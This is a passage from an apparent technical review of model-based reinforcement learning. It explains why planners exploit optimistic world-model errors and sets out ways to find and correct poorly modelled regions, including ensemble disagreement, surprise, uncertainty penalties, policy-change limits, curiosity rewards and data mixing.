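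In their next experiment, He and colleagues saved each agent at several points in its training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy that the agent was following when the model was saved, so the behaviour that was predicted well changed as the agent's behaviour changed. Unlikely sequences may be harder to predict, but this result suggests that their difficulty isn't the only reason models predict them poorly.

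In the pole and landing tasks, early models made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later. If a model doesn't predict that a better policy will earn more reward, searching the model for longer won't find that policy. The effect was weaker in *Breakout*, where the researchers looked only five steps ahead.

MuZero's search normally concentrates on actions its policy already favours. When the researchers then removed this guidance and made the search treat all actions alike, planning with the learned model failed completely in the landing task and *Breakout*. In the pole task it worked to some extent, but much less well than planning with a perfect model.

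With the guidance restored, planning improved on the policy alone by a limited amount in the pole and landing tasks, but not in *Breakout*. In the pole task, He and colleagues confirmed that the guided search followed sequences for which the model's predictions were more accurate. The policy thus helps MuZero by pointing to promising actions and by keeping the search where the model is reliable.

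This may also help explain why MuZero's learned model seemed as good as a perfect one in Go. MuZero's policy guided the search there too, so the search seldom depended on moves the agent would rarely play. He and colleagues limit their conclusions to standard MuZero, and versions with extra training losses might generalise better.

### Why planners favour optimistic errors

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its value, and the largest overestimates tend to occur where the model is least accurate.

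In the two-room grid, suppose the best route through room A is worth 10 and the model values it correctly. Every route through room B is worth 5, but the model's estimate for each is off by 8, and is equally likely to be 13 or −3. The errors for different routes are independent.

| Routes through room B that the planner considers | Chance that it chooses one of them | Average reward it collects |
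|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 5.6 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 5.0 |

The model's errors about room B average zero, but a planner that considers ten routes almost always picks one for which the model's estimate is 13 and the actual value is 5. Searching longer makes this worse, because each extra route is another chance to find an overestimate. If all the routes had the same error, considering more of them would make no difference, and the planner would choose wrongly half the time.

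The same holds more generally. Let Vᵢ be the true value of plan i and V̂ᵢ the model's estimate, with errors that average zero for every plan. Then

average of the highest V̂ᵢ ≥ the highest Vᵢ.

The plan with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated. This is because the highest estimate is never lower than the estimate for the truly best plan, which is right on average. Decision analysts call the resulting disappointment the optimiser's curse.

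Underestimates can persist because they keep the agent away from the places it has misjudged. If room B contained a route worth 12 and the model valued it at 4, the agent would stay in room A and never collect the data that could correct the mistake. An overestimate, by contrast, leads the agent to the place, where new data can correct the model if the agent keeps training it. But an agent that learns only from fixed recordings gets no new data, and a robot may break something before it learns.

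Errors like the imagined fruit grasp are worse than random ones because they all overestimate success. Suppose a careful grasp works 95% of the time and a quick one works 50% of the time. In a simulator where both always succeed, a planner that favors faster actions will choose the quick one.

### Small errors that matter and large ones that don't

The size of a model's error doesn't determine how much the error harms a decision. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two small examples.

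In the first case, an agent chooses between two actions that may lead to a reward c. Action 0 succeeds with probability 1/2, which the model predicts correctly. Action 1 succeeds with probability 1/2 − ε/2, but the model predicts 1/2 + ε/2. If ε is 0.02, the true chance is 49% and the predicted chance is 51%. However small ε is, the planner chooses action 1, even though action 0 is more likely to succeed.

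A single mistake of this kind, though, loses the agent only cε/2 on average, or 1% of the reward in this case, because a tiny error can reverse only a choice between options that are almost equally good. These small losses can still add up if the agent faces similar choices at every step.

In the second example, the model never predicts the complete next state correctly, but the planner still makes the best choice. Each action leads to a state described by two variables, y and v, and the reward depends only on y. The model predicts y perfectly, but v is always 0 in the real environment and always 1 in the model. Every policy still has the right value because the error doesn't affect the reward. The error is harmless only while the reward doesn't depend on v, just as the robot with the crude model of two alcoves did well until it had to fetch a parcel from one of them.

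Zhu and colleagues conclude that one should ask whether a model is good enough for a particular comparison. Suppose that three actions succeed with probabilities of 25%, about 25% and 75%. A model that may be off by a few percentage points is good enough for choosing the third action over the first, but not for choosing between the first and the second. They propose switching from an agent's usual behaviour to a new plan only if

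predicted gain > possible model error + possible estimation error.

In simulated environments with 16 states and four actions, this rule reduced the share of harmful changes that the agent adopted from 5.10% to 0.30% across 11,520 proposed changes. The rule also rejects good plans when the evidence for them is too weak, and close choices need a lot of evidence. In both the theory and the experiments, halving the true difference between two options required about four times as much data.

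Another result concerns finding the cause of a bad decision. A robot might stand in front of three doors, where only the third is certain to lead to a reward of 10. The robot's model predicts that all three lead nowhere. Its planner compares only the first two doors and picks the first if they are tied. The first door does lead nowhere, so the model's prediction is correct every time the robot acts.

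If the second door also leads to the reward, the robot would have earned 10 with a correct model, so the model caused the failure. If the second door leads nowhere, a correct model wouldn't have helped, and the failure comes from the planner, which never considers the third door. The robot's records are identical in both cases, however long it keeps going, so someone has to try the second door to find out which is true. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 400 pairs of environments that differed only in one untried action. They identified the cause correctly 50.25% of the time from the existing records alone, about the same as guessing, and every time with targeted trials.

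### Obstacles that fade during a rollout

A planner may also fail because its predictions of the future leave out a fact that is clear in the present. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues studied this in a driving simulator in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026). While the car drives, their world model corrects its hidden state with each new camera image. During planning, it has no future images, so it has to predict each state from the previous one and the planned action.

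The researchers trained a probe to detect from the hidden state whether there was an obstacle ahead. They tested it on 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without, first on states that included the current image and then on states the model had predicted up to 15 steps ahead. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstacle sequence than to a randomly chosen clear one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

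| State | AUC |
|---|---|
| With the current image | 0.851 |
| Predicted 1 step ahead | 0.788 |
| Predicted 5 steps ahead | 0.768 |
| Predicted 10 steps ahead | 0.742 |
| Predicted 15 steps ahead | 0.707 |

The gap between the probe's average scores for obstacle and clear sequences shrank by 57% over the 15 steps. When the simulator supplied the obstacles' exact positions, the car avoided all 28. Without those positions and the steering aids that relied on them, it avoided none, even after the researchers changed the planner's objective to favour states that resembled a clear road.

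Some of the decline may come from the probe. Kwon and colleagues trained it on states that included an image, and predicted states may encode the same information differently. They argue that a fixed difference would cause one drop at the first step and no further decline. But the difference could grow as the rollout gets longer, and nearly half of the total drop in AUC occurred at the first step. A probe trained on predicted states would show more clearly how much of the decline comes from the probe.

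The planner's failure could also have other causes, since the researchers removed six aids at once and an AUC of 0.707 means some information about the obstacles remained. They studied only one training run and did not test whether more examples of obstacles would have slowed the fading.

The planner received no signal that obstacles were disappearing from its predictions. Disagreement among the model's five separate predictors was supposed to indicate uncertainty, but they disagreed about as much on a clear road as in front of an obstacle. Their disagreement distinguished the two cases with an AUC of only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

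## How can poorly modelled places be found and corrected?

Error maps and the certificates of Lu and colleagues both require knowledge of what really happens at each place, which is rarely available outside a simulator. A deployed agent therefore needs indirect signs that its model of a place is poor. It can then avoid that place or collect more data there, though both options have drawbacks.

### Visit counts

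The simplest way to find poorly modelled places is to count how often the agent has tried each action in each state, since estimates based on few tries have large standard errors.

Counting visits works poorly in large environments. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) points out that guarantees that depend on a minimum count for every state and action don't scale, even when the number of states is finite. An agent with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so nearly all its counts would be zero or one. Counts also don't reflect how difficult a place is to model or how much the model can carry over from similar places.

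### Disagreement among models

A second method is to train several models on the same data, starting each from different random parameters. Where data are plentiful, they largely determine the predictions, so the models agree. Where data are scarce, each model fills the gap differently. For K models with predictions f₁ to f_K and average prediction f̄, the disagreement about action a in state s is

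u(s, a) = Σ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²/(K − 1), summed over the K models.

Disagreement between models can help distinguish errors caused by too little data from those caused by randomness. If a machine in room B tosses a fair coin, every model eventually predicts heads with a probability of 50%. The models then agree, even though none of them can predict the next toss.

The weakness of this method is that models can agree and be wrong. For a true value y,

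average of (fₖ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (fₖ − f̄)².

Disagreement between models captures only the variance term of their error. Suppose five models predict that a robot will roll 8.9, 9, 9, 9 and 9.1 metres down a corridor, but a thick carpet stops it after 5. The average squared error is 16.004, and disagreement accounts for only 0.004 of it.

Copies of a model are most likely to make the same error when their training data contain a misleading pattern. In GameNGen's recordings, a shot usually meant that an enemy was present. Five copies of the model trained on those recordings would probably all add an enemy when a player fired down an empty corridor. Different random starting points don't help, because all five copies learn the same pattern. The five predictors in Kwon and colleagues' driving model likewise gave almost no warning near obstacles.

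Ghosh tested a different signal, which needs only one model. He fitted a probability distribution around each model's predictions and compared its width on familiar and unfamiliar transitions. In the corridor with a passing bay, the distributions were typically four to seven times as wide on unfamiliar transitions as on familiar ones when the observations were accurate. When the observations were noisy, the distributions were already wide on familiar transitions and hardly wider on unfamiliar ones. For one type of model, the width was about 0.9 on Ghosh's scale for both kinds of transition, so it could not be used to tell them apart.

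The width can also stay the same because the model has learned the place. For Ghosh's main model, the typical increase in width on unfamiliar transitions fell from 3.1 times to none as the share of random actions in the training data rose from 1% to 99%. The more varied data had probably made those transitions less unfamiliar. An unchanged width therefore isn't enough to tell whether a model has learned a place or is still inaccurate there.

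### Estimating a model's knowledge boundary

Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (2026), use disagreement between networks to estimate where a world model's predictions stop being reliable. They add five small networks to DreamerV3 and train each to predict the encoding of the next observation. The agent earns extra reward for going where the networks disagree, which brings in new data from those places. The system also discards imagined rollouts with too much disagreement, so the policy doesn't learn from them.

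Disagreement normally grows during a rollout, so a single threshold would penalise the later steps of every rollout. Liu and colleagues instead flag a state if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the recent average for that step, and discard the rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged. This worked better than pooling all the steps.

After 100,000 training steps on a simulated highway, the new agent's average reward was 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3 and 413 for the best competing agent. The extra reward and the filter each improved on DreamerV3 when used alone. The new agent's crash score was worse, 3,064 compared with 2,449, but it drove 502 metres instead of 391, so the crash scores per metre were about the same. The new agent scored highest on four of five Atari games chosen because DreamerV3 struggles with them.

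These scores show that the agent learned better behaviour, but not that the discarded rollouts were the inaccurate ones. The filter also compares each rollout only with the average disagreement, so if the networks disagreed strongly about every rollout, the average would rise too and the filter would discard few of them.

### Surprise

Surprise is the gap between what a model predicts and what the agent then observes. Unlike disagreement between models, it can reveal an error that all the models share. For example, if they all predict that a robot will keep moving across a carpet, surprise will be high when it stops. But the agent has to visit a place before surprise can be measured there, so surprise can't be used to check an imagined future.

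Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2026), measure surprise from the model's hidden state. Before an image arrives, the model assigns a probability p(z) to each possible hidden state z. After the image arrives, it assigns a new probability q(z). Surprise is then

Σ q(z) · ln(q(z)/p(z)), summed over the hidden states.

If a model gives a 90% chance that a door is open and the image raises this to 99%, the surprise is 0.07. If the image lowers it to 10%, the surprise is 1.76.

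Zollicoffer and colleagues use surprise to detect faulty sensors. A car with several sensors uses the combination that produces the least surprise. With a single camera, the system checks how well the model can reconstruct the image. If the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the system tries to clean the image. If that fails, it ignores the image and relies on the model's prediction.

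In simulated driving with a corrupted camera, this method scored higher than the alternatives for all four types of corruption shown. In another test, the researchers corrupted 75% of the input frames for Cosmos, a large video model, in a task where a robot pours a drink. Rejecting bad frames raised the average quality of the generated video from 0.755 to 0.810.

When a system relies on predictions instead of camera input, the model's hidden state can drift away from the real situation. A more basic problem is that either a faulty sensor or an inaccurate model can cause surprise, so surprise alone can't identify which is wrong. When a car meets snow for the first time, its cameras may be working perfectly. A system that favours unsurprising observations could then reject the images that would correct its model. The experiments corrupted the sensors and left the environment unchanged, so they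 don't test this case.

### Penalising uncertainty

Once an agent has some estimate of where its model is unreliable, it can plan to stay away. A common method is to subtract a penalty from each predicted reward:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ · u(s, a),

where u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, applied this idea to agents that learn only from fixed recordings. MOPO subtracts a penalty of this kind. MOReL instead ends an imagined rollout with a low reward when it reaches a situation where the models disagree too much.

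In the earlier two-room example, the planner valued a route through room B at 13, when it was worth only 5, and so preferred it to a route in room A worth 10. If the total uncertainty along the room B route is 8 and λ is 0.5, its adjusted value is 13 − 0.5 × 8 = 9, so the planner stays in room A. However, the planner also rejects a room B route with the same uncertainty that really is worth 12, because its adjusted value is 8.

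As with underestimates, the agent then never collects the data that would correct the problem. The penalty also depends on the uncertainty estimate. If all the models predict that the bad route is worth 13, the penalty is close to zero and the agent takes the route.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Deep SPI (deep safe policy improvement) limits how much the policy can change between rounds of data collection, which avoids the need to estimate uncertainty at each place.

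Delgrange and colleagues explain the danger with an environment of four regions: a start, a passage, a goal and a trap. From the start, one action leads through the passage to the goal, where the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step. Another action leads to the trap, where all rewards are negative. The current policy almost never takes the second action, so the model's errors about the trap hardly affect the training loss. The model wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to part of the trap, so a planner that relies on the model goes there every time.

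Deep SPI restricts the ratio between each action's new and old probability in every state:

2 − C ≤ new probability/old probability ≤ C, with C between 1 and 2.

Suppose the agent enters the trap 0.1% of the time and C is 1.1. After one update, it can do so at most 0.11% of the time. It would need at least 66 updates to reach 50%, and each round of new data would include more visits to the trap, which could be used to correct the model.

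Delgrange and colleagues proved a limit on the model's error for the new policy. Let ρ be the largest factor by which any action's probability rises, and let E_R and E_P be the average reward and transition errors on data from the old policy. If L is the average length of an episode, then

|real return − predicted return| ≤ L · (E_R/γ + K · E_P)/(1/ρ − γ).

K depends on how smoothly the model's predictions vary between similar states. This limit uses average errors on data the agent already has, unlike the uniform version of the simulation lemma, but it holds only if ρ stays below 1/γ. With γ = 0.9, a 10% rise in one action's probability makes the limit 11 times looser than for an unchanged policy. With γ = 0.99, no probability can rise by more than about 1% per update.

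Small policy updates slow learning about places the agent seldom visits. If the model wrongly undervalues a region, planning can make visits to it even rarer. With C = 1.1, 66 updates can cut the probability of an action from one in a thousand to about one in a million. Delgrange and colleagues proved that small updates eventually lead to the best policy, but their proof assumes that the environment is finite and that the agent knows exactly how good each action is.

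They also built a small maze in which a rare branch looks much like a common one but punishes an action that the common branch rewards. PPO, a standard algorithm, encoded the ends of the two branches as the same state and reached a return of about 4.8. Deep SPI encoded them as different states and reached about 8. Across 57 Atari games with added randomness, Deep SPI scored higher overall than PPO, and its model predicted transitions more accurately than the model of a version without the restriction on model-driven changes.

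The algorithm discourages large policy changes but doesn't forbid them, so the theorem's conditions may not always hold. The main Atari agent also learned its policy from real play. Its scores are therefore better evidence that the method learns useful representations than that planning in its model is safe.

### Rewarding exploration

The alternative is to send the agent to poorly modelled places deliberately, by giving it an extra reward for going there. Making this reward equal to the model's prediction error is an obvious choice, but it can keep the agent in places where the error never shrinks. For example, a television showing random static is unpredictable however long the agent watches it, so the agent keeps collecting the reward and stays in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

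Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, subtract the part of the error that training can't remove:

exploration reward = current error − estimated error after full training.

A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the last term by predicting the error that remains just after the model has learned from each new observation. If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the reward stays high and the agent keeps returning, which gives the critic more data to correct its estimate.

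They tested this on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Each square in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each square in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The model had to predict the pattern from the agent's position. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured its average error on the 450 learnable squares across five training runs.

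| What the agent earned exploration reward for | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Error above the true noise level, supplied by the researchers | 1.736 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.858 |
| Unfamiliar positions, measured by a separate network | 2.220 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.348 |
| Reduction in error after one update | 2.939 |
| Squares with low visit counts | 5.588 |
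| Raw prediction error | 7.114 |

A model that gives every pixel a 50% chance of being white has an error of 7.07. The model of the agent that sought raw prediction error therefore learned nothing useful about the learnable half. The critic's estimate for the noisy squares was within 5% of the true level after 400 steps, long before the model finished learning. The agent with the critic spent 70.9% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 42.6% for random movement.

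Visit counts did three times as badly as the critic. They direct an agent to every rarely visited square, whether or not there is anything to learn there. That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent moving at random also spent more than half of its final steps among the noisy squares and did much better. Random movement is unusually effective here because the grid is small and has no obstacles. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method in larger environments.

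The critic estimates the error that this particular model will be left with, including any error due to limited capacity. This saves the agent effort on places the model can't learn, but those places will stay poorly modelled even if a larger model could learn them.

### Mixing random actions into demonstrations

When a developer already has an expert policy, a simpler way to widen coverage is to replace some of the expert's actions with random ones. In Ghosh's experiments, each agent acted according to

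(1 − σ) · expert policy + σ · random policy,

so σ is the share of random choices. This is a milder form of the random walks that gave the taxi model such broad coverage. The table gives results for Ghosh's main model on the evenly sampled error maps described earlier, where an error of 1 is a miss of about one standard deviation.

| Share of random actions | Room with two doors, average error | Open arena, average error | Corridor, average error | Corridor, error in the bay divided by error elsewhere |
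|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 | 0.045 | 19.9 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.012 | 13.6 | 0.06 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.006 | 28.4 | 49 |

In the room and the arena, the model was more accurate when a larger share of actions were random. In the corridor, it was most accurate with an equal mix of random and non-random actions. It was severely inaccurate in the bay only when almost all actions were random. Using the bay properly takes two agents, and Ghosh notes that random actions can disrupt the cooperation the model needs to observe.

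Coverage can't explain all of this. With 1% random actions, the agents never entered the bay during training, yet the model's errors there were smaller than elsewhere in the corridor. Ghosh cautions that the share of random actions changes both how difficult the data are and how well they cover the space.

The ratio can also be misleading when the average error changes. In the arena, Ghosh compared error in the area where the agents can sense each other with error outside it. As random actions increased from 1% to 99%, the ratio rose from 5.5 to 11, while the average error fell to less than a seventh of its original value. Error fell in both areas, but by a larger proportion outside.

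Ghosh then widened the bay fivefold without retraining the models, which opened up 96 map cells that no agent could have reached before. For the main model trained with 1% random actions, the typical error was 443 in these new cells and 12 in the cells that both layouts shared. With 50% random actions, the two errors were about equal. Noisy observations reduced the ratio between the errors at 1% from 36 to 4, so a developer who tested only with noisy sensors could easily underestimate how much worse the model was in the new cells.

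Random actions helped less when Ghosh rearranged the layout. The typical error on three rearranged layouts was 1.9 times the model's error in its original layout when 1% of training actions were random, and 5.3 times when 99% were. Part of this difference arises because the models trained on more random data had smaller original errors. Still, random actions inside one building provide no direct evidence about coordinates outside it.

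They can also be dangerous. Ghosh advises against applying them uniformly to physical robots without a separate safety system, and suggests applying them selectively instead.

### Keeping failures in the data

Sometimes the necessary data exist, but the way a developer selects them makes them misleading. Suppose players succeed at a task in 20% of ordinary recordings. If half the training data is ordinary recordings and the other half contains only successes, the success rate in the training data is 60%.

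Hafner and colleagues used the selected successes to teach Dreamer 4's agent to imitate players, but kept them out of the world model's prediction training. Sampling the other recordings uniformly keeps failures at their natural frequency but leaves coverage uneven, because each situation appears only as often as players reached it.

While the agent practised in the world model, the developers also penalised its policy for moving too far from a frozen copy of the policy it had learned by imitating players. The finished agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%, without having practised in the real game. Because the system combined many techniques, these results don't show how much the choice of data contributed.

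### How much data should go to rare places?

Even coverage uses data that could have improved the model in places the agent visits often. Suppose the two rooms in the grid are equally hard to model, and typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. The table compares three ways to divide the same amount of data between the rooms. Errors are scaled so that 1 is the error in a room that gets all the data.

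| Share of data from room B | Average error if 5% of the agent's future steps are in room B | Average error if 50% are |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.20 | 2.75 |
| 12% | 1.16 | 1.98 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 |

If the agent's work stays the same, the best share of the data for room B is about 12%, which is more than its share of the visits but far less than half. Splitting the data equally between the rooms would make the average error about 22% higher. But if the agent later has to spend half its time in room B, an equal split would roughly halve the error compared with data collected in proportion to its earlier visits.

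Balancing the data between rooms has a second drawback for a small model, which more data can't remove. Under the earlier capacity formula, room A gets 81% of the capacity when it supplies 95% of the data, but only 50% when the data are split evenly, which raises the model's error in room A by about 63%. That may be worthwhile for a robot that could be sent anywhere in the building, but not for one that will never deliver to room B.
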